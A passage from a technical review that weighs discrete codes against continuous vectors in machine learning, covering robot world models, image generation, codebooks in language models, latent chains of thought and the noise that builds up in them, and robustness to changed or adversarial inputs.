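In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) came to prefer the opposite format. Their simulated robots observe measurements such as joint angles and act by setting continuous forces. The world model has no decoder and learns its representation by predicting the next representation and the reward. Each state has 512 parts, each made of two numbers. Finite scalar quantisation rounds one number to one of five levels and the other to one of three, so each part takes one of 15 codes.

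Across 20 tasks, the version with codes needed less experience to learn than the version with unrounded vectors, even when both were trained to predict a single next state by squared error. The version with codes improved further when its world model treated the next state as a random draw from the codes and trained on a classification loss. Adding randomness to the unrounded version sometimes helped on DeepMind Control, a set of tasks that includes walking and running, but made it much worse on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm.

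They then tried other formats for the codes. Using one-hot vectors throughout stopped the agent from learning, so they kept the codebook vectors for predicting the next state and changed the format only for the networks that predict rewards and choose actions. With one-hot vectors, these networks learned from as little experience as before on every task except making a humanoid walk, but training took much longer because each part of the state needed 15 numbers instead of two.

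These results conflict less than they seem to, because the codebook vectors in the two papers carry different kinds of information. Finite scalar quantisation puts the codes on a grid, so neighbouring codes can stand for similar joint angles. One-hot vectors discard this order because they are all the same distance apart (√2). The grid worlds had little order to discard, since an agent either has a key or doesn't. A learned codebook also doesn't arrange its codes on a grid. Scannell and colleagues suggest that one-hot vectors may suit distinct categories such as fruits.

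The two experiments also changed different parts of the agent. Meyer and colleagues changed how the world model represents the predicted next state. Scannell and colleagues kept a world model that predicts by giving every code a score, much like the one-hot model in the grid worlds, and changed only the input to the other networks. Both results would fit the rule that a world model should predict the next state as a choice among codes, then pass it on in a format that keeps any order the codes have. Neither experiment tests this rule directly.

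The papers do disagree somewhat about discreteness itself. Codes from finite scalar quantisation are neither binary nor sparse, and they still beat unrounded vectors. But such codes also lie in a fixed range, which could account for part of the gain. A comparison with TD-MPC2, a strong continuous agent, helps here, because its vectors already have bounded values. Scannell and colleagues replaced them with random draws from their codes and adjusted the training to match. Performance improved somewhat on ten DeepMind Control tasks and stayed about the same on ten Meta-World tasks. Putting the codes into DreamerV3, which already had a discrete representation in one-hot form, brought no improvement. So the benefit of discreteness in robot control looks real but modest, and it depends on the task. (Whether rounding also stops errors from building up over many simulated steps is a matter for *Noise,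 changed inputs and long chains of reasoning*.)

When this agent plans, it averages all the codes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of selecting a next code. If a number is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the agent plans with 0.25, which is not one of the allowed values. The later networks still compute a reward from it, and Scannell and colleagues found that this works well, probably because the codes are in order. This bears on step 2 of the claim, that nothing off the list is a state at all, because a model can have a list of valid states and still do much of its computation with states that aren't on it.

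### Image generation

The cost of rounding is easiest to see in pictures, where it removes fine detail. Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, then compare the averages and the spread of the features that it computes:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

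Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 0.5 and 1.5, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

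gFID measures how well the whole system generates new pictures, and rFID applies the same measure to rebuilt pictures. Lower is better for both. Both scores describe sets of pictures, so a good score doesn't guarantee that any one picture looks right.

Continuous vectors lose less detail than discrete codes, but they are harder to predict. Suppose an autoregressive generator is producing a picture piece by piece, and the next piece is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A generator with a codebook gives each code a probability of 50% and picks one. A generator trained to predict the number by squared error will predict the average, 0.5, which is a grey that never occurs.

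Continuous generators therefore need extra components. MAR, for example, generates each vector with a small diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample over many small steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Discrete Tokens* that training is still difficult. Continuous vectors have no fixed bounds, so the generator can produce vectors unlike any in its training data, and these cause visible flaws in the picture.

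Their own system, DisCon, uses both kinds of representation:

1. An existing discrete generator, RAR-XXL, produces a sequence of codes, which sets the broad structure of the picture.
2. A continuous generator, adapted from MAR, reads the codes and produces continuous vectors, which supply the detail.
3. A decoder turns the continuous vectors into a picture and never receives the codes.

The continuous generator only has to learn which details go with a given structure, which is a much narrower task than learning what pictures look like in general. Zheng and colleagues compared DisCon with earlier models on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

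| Model | What it generates | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XXL | Codes | 2.28 | 1.48 |
| MAR-H | Continuous vectors, in stages | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| DisCon-L | Codes, then continuous vectors | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| LightningDiT | Continuous vectors, by diffusion | 0.28 | 1.35 |

RAR-XXL, which uses discrete codes, loses nearly twice as much detail when reconstructing images as MAR-H, which uses continuous vectors, but the images RAR-XXL generates score slightly better. Discrete codes are easier to predict, and this slightly more than makes up for the lost detail.

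DisCon-L has a better autoencoder than MAR-H, so the table overstates what the codes contributed. When Zheng and colleagues tested the codes with MAR's original autoencoder, the codes lowered the gFID from 1.55 to 1.40. They also cut the time per picture from 1.68 to 0.32 seconds, because the continuous generator needed 32 steps instead of 256. This is good evidence that codes make continuous vectors easier to generate, but the systems compared aren't equal in size. DisCon-L's count of 558 million parameters leaves out RAR-XXL, which has 1.5 billion and must run first.

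Most of the quality also comes from the codes. In Zheng and colleagues' own runs, RAR-XXL scored 1.50 alone and 1.38 with the continuous stage. For two smaller versions of RAR, adding this stage lowered the score from 1.97 to 1.87 and from 1.74 to 1.71. They conclude that the continuous stage helps more when the discrete generator is stronger, but the smallest version improved by 0.10, almost as much as the largest, which improved by 0.12.

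LightningDiT uses the same continuous autoencoder as DisCon but no codes, and it scores 1.35 with 675 million parameters. Its lead of 0.03 over DisCon is too small to rank the two, but the result shows that pictures of this quality don't require codes. Continuous vectors seem to be a problem mainly for generators that work piece by piece. Zheng and colleagues reply that such generators are easier to combine with language models, which is a reason to want one but is unrelated to picture quality.

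### Robot actions

A robot controller can use discrete codes to represent its movements instead of its observations. In *The Compression Gap*, Shiba (2026) tested whether discrete and continuous controllers benefit equally from a better vision encoder, the network that turns camera images into vectors.

Both of his controllers plan the next 32 movements of a simulated robot arm at once. Diffusion Policy generates them as continuous numbers. OAT generates eight codes, each from a codebook of 1,000, and a decoder turns the codes into movements. The eight codes carry at most 8 × log₂ 1,000, or about 80 bits. A later stage can't recover information that an earlier stage has discarded (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so the movements OAT produces can reflect at most 80 bits of what the camera recorded. A better encoder can't help if the existing one already fills those 80 bits.

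Shiba trained both controllers on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The encoders ranged from ResNet-18, a small network that produced 64 numbers per image, to newer ones that produced over 1,000. The table shows how often the arm completed its task.

| Vision encoder | Continuous movements | Movements from 1,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.4% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 57.6% | 57.4% |
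| SigLIP 2 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| DINOv2 | 63.8% | 51.0% |

With ResNet-18, discrete codes outperformed continuous movements by 17 points, but with DINOv2 they were 13 points behind. The better choice thus depended on the encoder, and testing only ResNet-18 would have led to the wrong conclusion about the newer ones. Replacing ResNet-18 with SigLIP added 21 points to the continuous controller and 26 to a larger version of it, but only 3.6 to the discrete controller.

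The pattern is more convincing than Shiba's explanation of it. A larger version of the discrete controller gained 10.4 points from SigLIP, even though the limit was still 80 bits. The discrete controller also performed worse with SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 than with ResNet-18, whereas a limit on information should have left its performance about the same.

He also tested the explanation by enlarging the codebook, which should let the benefit of a better encoder through.

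| Codes | Limit | With ResNet-18 | With SigLIP | Gain from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 bits | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 points |
| 1,920 | 87 bits | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.2 points |
| 4,375 | 97 bits | 54.6% | 58.6% | 4.0 points |

The gain from using SigLIP instead of ResNet-18 grew to 15.2 points because the result with ResNet-18 fell by 11 points, while the result with SigLIP barely changed. With the largest codebook, the gain returned to its original size. Shiba treats the 15.2 points as causal evidence that the small codebook had hidden the difference between the encoders. But if the 80-bit limit had been restricting the controller, its results with SigLIP should have improved as the limit rose, and they improved by only 1.2 points.

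Each figure is also the best result from a single training run, evaluated every 50 epochs. With 500 trials per evaluation, random variation between trials gives each figure a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two figures a standard error of about 3. The gains of 3.6 and 4.0 points could therefore be noise. The drop to 42.6% is too large for variation between trials alone to explain, but one unlucky training run could explain it.

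The arm may need fewer than 80 bits to complete its tasks, so a limit of 80 bits is not necessarily too low. A more direct test would be to encode the demonstrated movements, decode them and run the result on the arm. If the arm still succeeded, the codebook would not be the obstacle. Shiba attributes the effect to the codebook's capacity, not to discreteness as such, and nothing in his results suggests that discreteness is the cause.

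### Inside language models

Language models already use a fixed vocabulary at their input and output. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran an early test of whether models could also use discrete codes in between. They inserted codebooks at every layer of small trained models, then trained the models further so that they could adapt. Each codebook replaced a vector with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction.

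The larger model has 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. The codebooks in the table are attached to its attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

| Model | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
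| 410 million parameters, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million parameters, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

At k = 8, performance fell about as much as it would from using a model less than half the size, although Tamkin and colleagues call the loss modest. The loss was smaller in a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories. Its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% with k = 8, and didn't fall at all with k = 100 and codebooks on its feedforward block (the part that processes each token separately).

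Raising k recovers performance, but it also makes the representation less discrete in practice. With k = 8 and a codebook of 1,000 codes, there are already about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations. The model also adds each sum of chosen codes to a continuous running vector that passes through all the layers. The codebook therefore does not list everything the model can represent.

But the codes made the model easier to interpret and control. On number sequences that moved between 100 known states, a code identified its state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues forced the model to use codes they had linked to football, the share of its texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 95%. For someone who wants to inspect a model, these gains might well justify losing a few points of accuracy.

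More recent work has used codebooks to improve a language model's predictions. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which predicts a rough summary of the next few tokens before it predicts the tokens themselves. The model averages the vectors of each group of four tokens into one vector, called a concept. It then applies product quantisation, which splits the concept into segments and represents each segment with one of 64 codes. To predict the next concept, the model gives a weight to every code in each segment and adds up the weighted codes. It uses the result to help predict each token.

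Liu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, at four sizes on 8 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table averages perplexity over four sets of text.

| Parameters in the original GPT-2 | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 101.9 | 99.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 |
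| 355 million | 52.6 | 52.6 | 43.1 | 40.5 |
| 774 million | 36.4 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 29.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.7 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 26.4 |

ConceptLM beats the GPT-2 with extra layers at every size, even though the two have about the same number of parameters, so the improvement doesn't come from size alone. Liu and colleagues estimate that ConceptLM matches the largest ordinary model with 76% of the training tokens or 63% of the parameters.

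Comparing ConceptLM with ContextLM is a better test of discreteness, because ContextLM also works with groups of tokens but represents them with continuous vectors and has no codebook. ContextLM achieved 68% to 86% of ConceptLM's improvement over GPT-2 at the three smaller sizes, and did slightly better than ConceptLM at 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead at that size came from one of the four sets of text, and ConceptLM was ahead on the other three. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on nine tests of reading and reasoning, with about 45% correct.

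Most of the benefit therefore comes from working with groups of tokens, which doesn't require codes. Even the remaining difference may not come from discreteness, because ContextLM also lacks a separate training loss for predicting the next concept. ConceptLM also passes on a weighted blend of codes instead of a single code, and its training loss compares this blend with the continuous concept vector, not with the nearest code. Its predictions are therefore continuous, although the codebook restricts what they can be.

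Liu and colleagues also added concepts to an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it on 9.6 billion more tokens. Averaged across four benchmarks, it scored 0.4 points higher than the same model without concepts. The gain is small, and this is the result closest to models that people use.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Discrete codes work better than continuous vectors when the network that reads the representation is small for its task and the important differences are categorical, such as whether a door is open. They also suit a network that must predict one of several very different outcomes, because it can give each outcome a probability instead of averaging them. If people need to inspect or steer the model, codes may be worth using even if they make it somewhat less accurate.

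Continuous vectors are the better choice when small differences affect the output, as in image texture. They are also safer when other parts of the system may be replaced later, because a codebook that doesn't hurt performance with today's encoder might hurt it considerably with a better one. And if the network that takes the representation as input is large enough, discrete codes lose the main advantage they showed in the grid worlds.

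When data has both discrete and continuous structure, a model can use codes for the outline and continuous vectors for the detail, as DisCon does. This requires training and running two generators, so it makes sense to check first whether a good continuous generator is enough. If codes do help, their format should match what they represent, with one-hot vectors for unordered categories and points on a grid for quantities such as joint angles.

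## Noise, changed inputs and long chains of reasoning

Rounding a vector to a code can remove errors along with detail, because a vector that is slightly off often still rounds to the right code. Digital communication depends on this effect, and some researchers expect it to help neural networks reason over many steps and handle inputs that differ from their training data.

### What rounding does to noise

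Suppose 50 relays pass on a signal that is either 0 or 1, and the signal picks up random noise before each relay. An analogue relay passes on what it receives, noise included. A digital relay first rounds the signal to 0 or 1. The table shows how often the last relay's output is closer to the wrong number.

| Noise per relay (standard deviation) | Wrong with analogue relays | Wrong with digital relays |
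|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.0014% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 50% |

With noise of 0.1, a digital relay makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 0.5, five times its typical size. With noise of 0.3, each digital relay gets about 5% of signals wrong, and after 50 relays the result is no better than chance. The analogue relays also do badly at this level, but slightly better than the digital ones. Rounding therefore helps only when almost all of the noise is too small to push a signal out of its cell.

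### Tokens as relays

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes out before it answers. In a latent chain of thought, the model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of writing tokens. Coconut, a method from 2024, does this by feeding the model's final vector back in as its next input.

The forum post against neuralese treats each token as a digital relay. A token carries only about 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a vocabulary of about 100,000, but the author argues that this loss of information is worth accepting in a long chain. When a vector of 4,096 numbers is slightly off, nothing separates the error from the intended content. A wrong token is a definite choice, so the model can go back to it and try another. The author concedes that current vocabularies split numbers and names badly, and proposes a vocabulary of 500 to 1,000 tokens made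 for reasoning.

One commenter asked whether this argument implies that rounding a model's stored vectors should improve the model. The author replied that a model would benefit only if it were trained with the rounding. In an ordinary model, those vectors also carry noise from only one pass through the layers, because each pass starts from a clean token.

Another commenter asked why errors should build up over many passes but not over the many layers of a single pass. This objection is harder to answer, because a pass through a deep network is already a long chain of continuous steps, and it works. The author replied that noise stays small over a short chain, but admitted not knowing how long the chain can get before it doesn't. That limit also depends on whether each step enlarges or shrinks the errors it receives.

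### How errors grow without rounding

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, derive a formula for this. In their model, each step computes the next vector from the previous one and adds fresh random noise. L is the largest factor by which a step can stretch the distance between two vectors. A step therefore multiplies the existing squared error by at most L², then adds the squared size of the new noise. If that noise counts as 1, the expected squared error after M steps is at most

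1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2M−2) = (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

When L is 1, the sum is M. Zou and colleagues state the result as an equality, but their proof supports only an upper bound.

| L | Squared error after 6 steps | Squared error after 50 steps | Error after 50 steps, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 7.8 | about 1,270 | 36 |
| 1 | 6 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Errors can thus explode in a continuous chain, but if L is below 1, the squared error never exceeds 1/(1 − L²), however long the chain. Zou and colleagues observed that successive vectors in their latent chains moved closer together over six steps and settled in a small region, as they would if the steps were contracting.

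Contraction shrinks errors, but it also shrinks the differences that the model needs. At L = 0.9, two vectors that start 1 apart are at most about 0.005 apart after 50 steps. A model that relied on contraction alone would lose its intermediate results unless it could recompute them from the question. Rounding avoids this because it removes all differences within a cell but keeps the codes apart. A continuous network can learn something similar, as Nam and colleagues' attractor network does when its vectors settle into separate basins.

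For chains of tokens, Zou and colleagues prove that noise does not affect the outcome as long as it never changes which token has the highest score. This is true almost by definition. It also makes the comparison with vectors uneven, because the theorem about vectors covers all noise, including the damaging kind that the token theorem excludes.

Their result on margins is more informative. If the leading token has probability p, its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). At 99% the margin is at least 4.6, while at 60% it may be as small as 0.4. Rounding therefore gives the most protection when the leading token already has a high probability, and little when the top two scores are close.

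### What a wrong code costs

When noise does push a vector into another cell, rounding turns a small error into a large one. The next step receives a valid code that stands for something else. If each step has a 0.1% chance of selecting the wrong code, the chance of at least one wrong code in 100 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over 1,000 steps it is 63%.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured this effect in formal proofs, where one wrong number usually makes the whole proof invalid. Their small language model wrote each number correctly about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers. If the errors are independent, about 3% of proofs should be valid. One of the 20 proofs was valid, which fits this estimate, but the sample is too small to confirm much.

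They then tested the rule without a model, by randomly replacing numbers in correct proofs. Across error rates from 1% to 50%, the rule predicted that 53.0% of the proofs would remain valid, and 55.8% did. The difference arose because some numbers could change without making the proof invalid.

On held-out examples, the same model got 96% of tokens right, but none of its proofs for a separate set of 218 problems passed. Zhou and Li then had the model choose only the steps of each proof, while an ordinary program did the arithmetic and gave the model the current result before each choice. Proofs for 191 of the 218 problems then passed. The numbers were already discrete before this change, so the gain came from computing them exactly.

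This rule assumes that nobody corrects mistakes, but the forum post argues for tokens partly because the model can go back and correct a wrong token. Written steps make that possible, though the model still has to detect the mistake. Rounding doesn't help it do so, because a wrong code is as valid an entry in the codebook as the right one.

The same trade-off applies to a world model that predicts many steps ahead. It benefits from rounding only if it rounds between steps. Scannell and colleagues' robot agent plans with a weighted average of codes instead of rounding to one, so error correction between simulated steps can't explain how well it plans.

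### Adding noise to language models

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which introduced Coconut, compared it with ordinary chains of thought in GPT-2. The model solved 42.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with tokens and 34.1% with latent steps. On ProsQA, where the model must link a series of made-up facts such as "every shumpus is a yumpus", it answered 77.5% of questions correctly with tokens and 97.0% with latent steps.

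Zou and colleagues attribute the weaker result in mathematics to accumulated noise, but their own formula makes this doubtful as a full explanation. Even at L = 1.05, the error after six steps is at most 2.8 times the error of one step. The latent chains for GSM8K were also about a third as long as the written ones, so they may have done worse simply because they involved less computation.

To test the explanation, they trained GPT-2 to reason either in tokens or in latent steps, and added random noise while it reasoned. On GSM8K, accuracy with tokens held steady under small noise and dropped sharply as the noise grew, while accuracy with latent steps began to fall at the lowest noise levels. The same noise harmed the latent chain much less on ProsQA, which suggests that finding a path needs a less exact vector than producing a number.

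The curves have the shape that the error-correction argument predicts, but the test favoured the written chains. In those chains, the noise entered just before the model chose each token, where rounding could remove it. It never reached the stored vectors from earlier tokens, which the model also uses. In the latent chains, the noise entered the vector that the model passed on. A fairer test would add noise to the middle layers in both versions.

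*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on VITAL, a model that mixes the two kinds of step. At each step, a small added network determines whether VITAL writes a token or feeds its vector back in. During training, VITAL learns to write the 20% of tokens in each reasoning step that a separate model rates most important, and to replace each stretch in between with one latent step. When Zhou and colleagues added noise to a 1-billion-parameter version, its accuracy on GSM8K fell less than Coconut's.

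Without noise, and after further training with rewards for correct and short reasoning, VITAL solved 46.0% of GSM8K problems in about 11 steps. Coconut solved 33.2% in 8 steps, and a model that wrote out all its reasoning solved 49.4% in about 28 steps. A few well-chosen tokens were enough to reach most of the accuracy of a fully written chain.

Another of their experiments helps show why. They varied which tokens a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote and averaged its accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems.

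| What the model writes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 71.3% |
| The most important tokens | 65.4% |
| Random tokens | 64.1% |
| The least important tokens | 62.1% |
| Nothing (Coconut) | 62.0% |

The benefit of tokens seems to come from recording particular results exactly. Unimportant tokens made almost no difference, though they should have helped too if tokens worked by clearing away noise. Numbers also made up a much larger share of what VITAL wrote than of a full chain of thought. However, later steps in this model can still read the latent vectors that came before a token, so a token doesn't clear away all earlier noise. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about chains made only of tokens.

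### Carrying an exact state through many steps

Zhou and Li also compared ways of carrying an intermediate result inside a 135-million-parameter model. The model had to apply an operation to a hidden state several times and then output the final state. They trained each version for the same number of steps, with two random seeds.

| How the model carries the state | Correct final states |
|---|---|
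| Continuous vector | 1% to 6% beyond two applications |
| Values rounded to codes | 10% to 15% |
| Values as codes and their labels as tokens, with training that moves from short to long chains | 100% at every length up to 16 |

Rounding the values was far from enough. Without the gradual training, writing the labels as tokens took three to four times as much training to work. Gradual training without the token labels scored about zero.

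Zhou and Li's experiment shows that their small model could learn an exact, repeated computation much more easily with a well-designed discrete state. They go too far in concluding that a state has to return to discrete symbols to survive from step to step. The continuous version failed after only two applications, too early for small errors to have built up, so it had probably never learned the task. Coconut also carries useful information through several continuous steps.

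### Training in vectors and answering in tokens

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on continuous chains of hundreds of steps. At each step, the model averages all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of selecting one token. It then adds random noise and passes the result to the next step. The noise lets the model try different chains, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to correct answers.

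Their "soft" version sharpens the probabilities before averaging, so an 80–20 split between two tokens becomes 94–6. Their "fuzzy" version sharpens them so strongly that it practically selects one token, then adds noise to it. Both pull the vector back towards the vocabulary at every step, which is a gentler form of rounding. The success of this training shows that noise is no obstacle when the model trains with it, but because of this rounding, it doesn't show that a chain could do without any correction.

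The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after training on GSM8K. All three versions reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test.

| Training | Correct at the first attempt | Correct in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 75.9% | 94.1% |
| Fuzzy | 76.7% | 97.4% |
| Soft | 77.2% | 97.9% |

The differences between training methods at the first attempt are within the variation between training runs. Over 32 attempts, soft and fuzzy training did better on most combinations of model and test, because the models kept a wider range of approaches. But Butt and colleagues found that models generally performed best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time, however they had been trained. They did not reproduce earlier reports that an ordinary model improves when it reasons in soft tokens. On this evidence, discrete chains remain the safer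 choice at test time, even though continuous chains are useful for exploring during training.

### When a latent chain needs fewer steps

A chain with fewer steps has fewer chances to go wrong, and for some problems vectors allow much shorter chains. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a problem as a network of small operations, some of which depend on the results of others. They prove that a chain of thought can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations. A latent chain needs only a number of steps proportional to the network's depth, which is the length of the longest sequence in which each operation depends on the one before.

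To add eight numbers, a chain of thought can write seven partial sums one after another. A latent chain can do it in three steps by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding 1,024 numbers this way would take 1,023 written sums or 10 latent steps. If each written sum had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. Ten latent steps with L = 1 would give an error only about three times as large as that of a single step.

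This saving requires a latent model large enough to hold many intermediate results at once. Xu and Sato tested a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly over the whole input. The table gives its accuracy on three of their tasks.

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
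| Finding the edit distance between two strings | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

Eight loops did about as well as 64 written steps on two of the tasks and much better on arithmetic. One loop takes more computation than one written token because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a comparable amount of time, since loops make better use of parallel hardware. Their proofs don't model noise, so they show how few steps a latent chain could take but not how reliable those steps would be.

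They also prove that chains of thought have an advantage over latent chains, under a standard assumption about the power of randomised algorithms. Some counting problems are too hard to solve exactly, but a computer can estimate the answer by trying random examples. A model that samples tokens can do this, but a latent chain, as they define it, can't, because its intermediate steps aren't random. The advantage comes from randomness rather than discreteness. Continuous reasoning can also be random, as it is in Butt and colleagues' models, which reason in noisy vectors.

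### Inputs that differ from the training data

Noise can also come from outside the network, as when a camera is out of focus or the lighting changes, and rounding may remove it in the same way. Several papers from 2021 and 2022 tried to use this to improve performance on changed inputs.

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, used codes for the messages that parts of a network send each other. They applied product quantisation to each message, with G segments that share one codebook of K codes. They then derived limits on how far a network's average error on n training examples can lie from its true average, taking the inputs in any one cell at a time. With codes, the limit is

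α √[(G ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

Without codes, for vectors with m entries, it is

α √[(m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n] + ςR/√n

Here α is the largest possible error, δ is the chance that the limit fails, ς measures how sharply the later layers react to a change, and R is the maximum length of the vectors. The last term disappears with codes, because differences within a cell no longer reach the later layers.

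Liu and colleagues give an example with 15 segments, 30 codes and vectors of 100,000 entries. With 10,000 training examples and δ at 5%, the limit on the difference between the two averages is about 0.05α with codes and at least 7.7α without. But the difference can never exceed 2α, so the second limit rules nothing out and doesn't show that the continuous network would do badly.

Both limits also exclude any accuracy the network loses through rounding. They apply only when new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so evidence on changed inputs has to come from experiments. Liu and colleagues report that discrete messages helped transformers, graph networks and modular networks generalise to new combinations of familiar parts.

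The *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, which Träuble, Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a layer that matches its input against one set of codes, the keys, and passes on another, the values. A fixed, pretrained encoder turns the input into vectors, and the layer finds the nearest keys. Only the values attached to those keys reach the rest of the network. If a changed input still selects the same keys, the output is exactly the same, so the later layers receive no evidence that the input was unusual (see *Why dividing a space into cells does not mark where knowledge ends*).

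The main purpose of this design was to let a network learn new classes without forgetting old ones. Training on a new class changes only the values of the keys that its examples select. Träuble and colleagues found that this reduced forgetting with several pretrained encoders. The design works as long as old and new classes use mostly different keys, which depends on how well the encoder already separates them.

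*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) added discrete codes to the input of an image classifier. Accuracy improved by up to 12% on seven variants of ImageNet, with changes such as corrupted pictures or drawings in place of photographs, and held up on ordinary ImageNet. The classifier still received the continuous pixel information, so the result supports adding codes to vectors, not replacing vectors with codes. Mao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the codes carrying less local texture, which made the classifier rely more on overall shape. If so, that part of the gain came from leaving out misleading detail, not from correcting random errors.

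### Changes that someone has chosen

Random noise is rarely the worst possible change to an input. An attacker can search for a change that is too small for a person to notice but still alters a classifier's answer. In 2018, Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, a discrete input format, as a defence against such changes.

The format replaces each brightness value with a row of bits that switch on in order as the brightness rises, like the column in a thermometer. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a brightness of 0.63 switches on the first six bits and leaves the other three off. Changing the brightness to 0.65 leaves all the bits the same. In the original tests, classifiers with this encoding seemed much harder to fool.

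Most of that robustness disappeared when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the encoding later the same year. The encoding had mainly made harmful changes harder for the original tests to find, and many of those changes still worked. Rounding may explain why so many remained. If brightness values are spread evenly, 54% of them lie within 0.03 of a threshold, so a change of that size can flip a bit in more than half of the values in an image. Random noise pushes only some of these values towards the threshold, but an attacker can choose the most harmful direction for each one.

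## Why dividing a space into cells does not mark where knowledge ends

Rounding protects a network from noise by removing small differences between inputs before they reach the later layers. To show where a model's knowledge ends, discreteness would have to do nearly the opposite and expose inputs that are very unlike the training data. The argument that it will do so starts from a real weakness of continuous models, which produce output for any input, even in regions with no training data.

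### Why a continuous generator fills the gaps

Suppose an image generator has to draw bananas and limes. Its network turns a random vector into a picture, and a small change to the vector makes a small change to the picture. Along any path from a vector that gives a banana to one that gives a lime, the pictures therefore change gradually from one fruit into the other, and some show neither.

Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2020), in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data*, prove that no amount of training can prevent this. Their proof applies to data in separate clusters with a gap of some width between them, and to a generator that reaches more than one cluster:

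1. Take all the starting vectors whose pictures belong to a cluster.
2. Because the generator is continuous, these vectors form separate closed regions, at least one for each cluster it reaches.
3. The space of all starting vectors is connected, which means that it is a single piece. Separate closed regions can't fill it, so some vectors lie outside them.
4. Those vectors take up some volume, and the random draw can land anywhere, so it sometimes picks one of them. The result is a picture that belongs to no cluster.

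The gap matters because if the data were all the negative and positive numbers, with only zero missing, a generator that copied its input would reproduce them perfectly. Luzi and colleagues also accept that some real datasets have no gap, since some handwritten 1s look like 7s.

How often a generator lands in a gap depends on how steep it is. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, consider two clusters a distance D apart, and a generator that stretches the distance between two starting vectors by at most a factor L. Crossing the gap then takes a strip of starting vectors at least D/L wide. If the vectors come from a standard normal distribution and the generator draws both clusters equally often, the share α of its pictures that belong to a cluster satisfies

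α + D / (√(2π) L) × exp(−½ [Φ⁻¹(α/2)]²) ≤ 1

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When D/L is 1, at most 64% of the pictures can belong to a cluster. A generator ten times as steep can reach 96%.

Luzi and colleagues propose a discrete remedy, a system that picks a class at random and then runs a separate generator trained only on that class. Each generator covers one class, so none has to cross the gap between classes. This repairs the fault that the proof describes, but that fault concerns only the pictures a model produces. The claim about limits also concerns the inputs a model receives, and a generator that never draws a cross between a banana and a lime still can't detect one on the supermarket scale.

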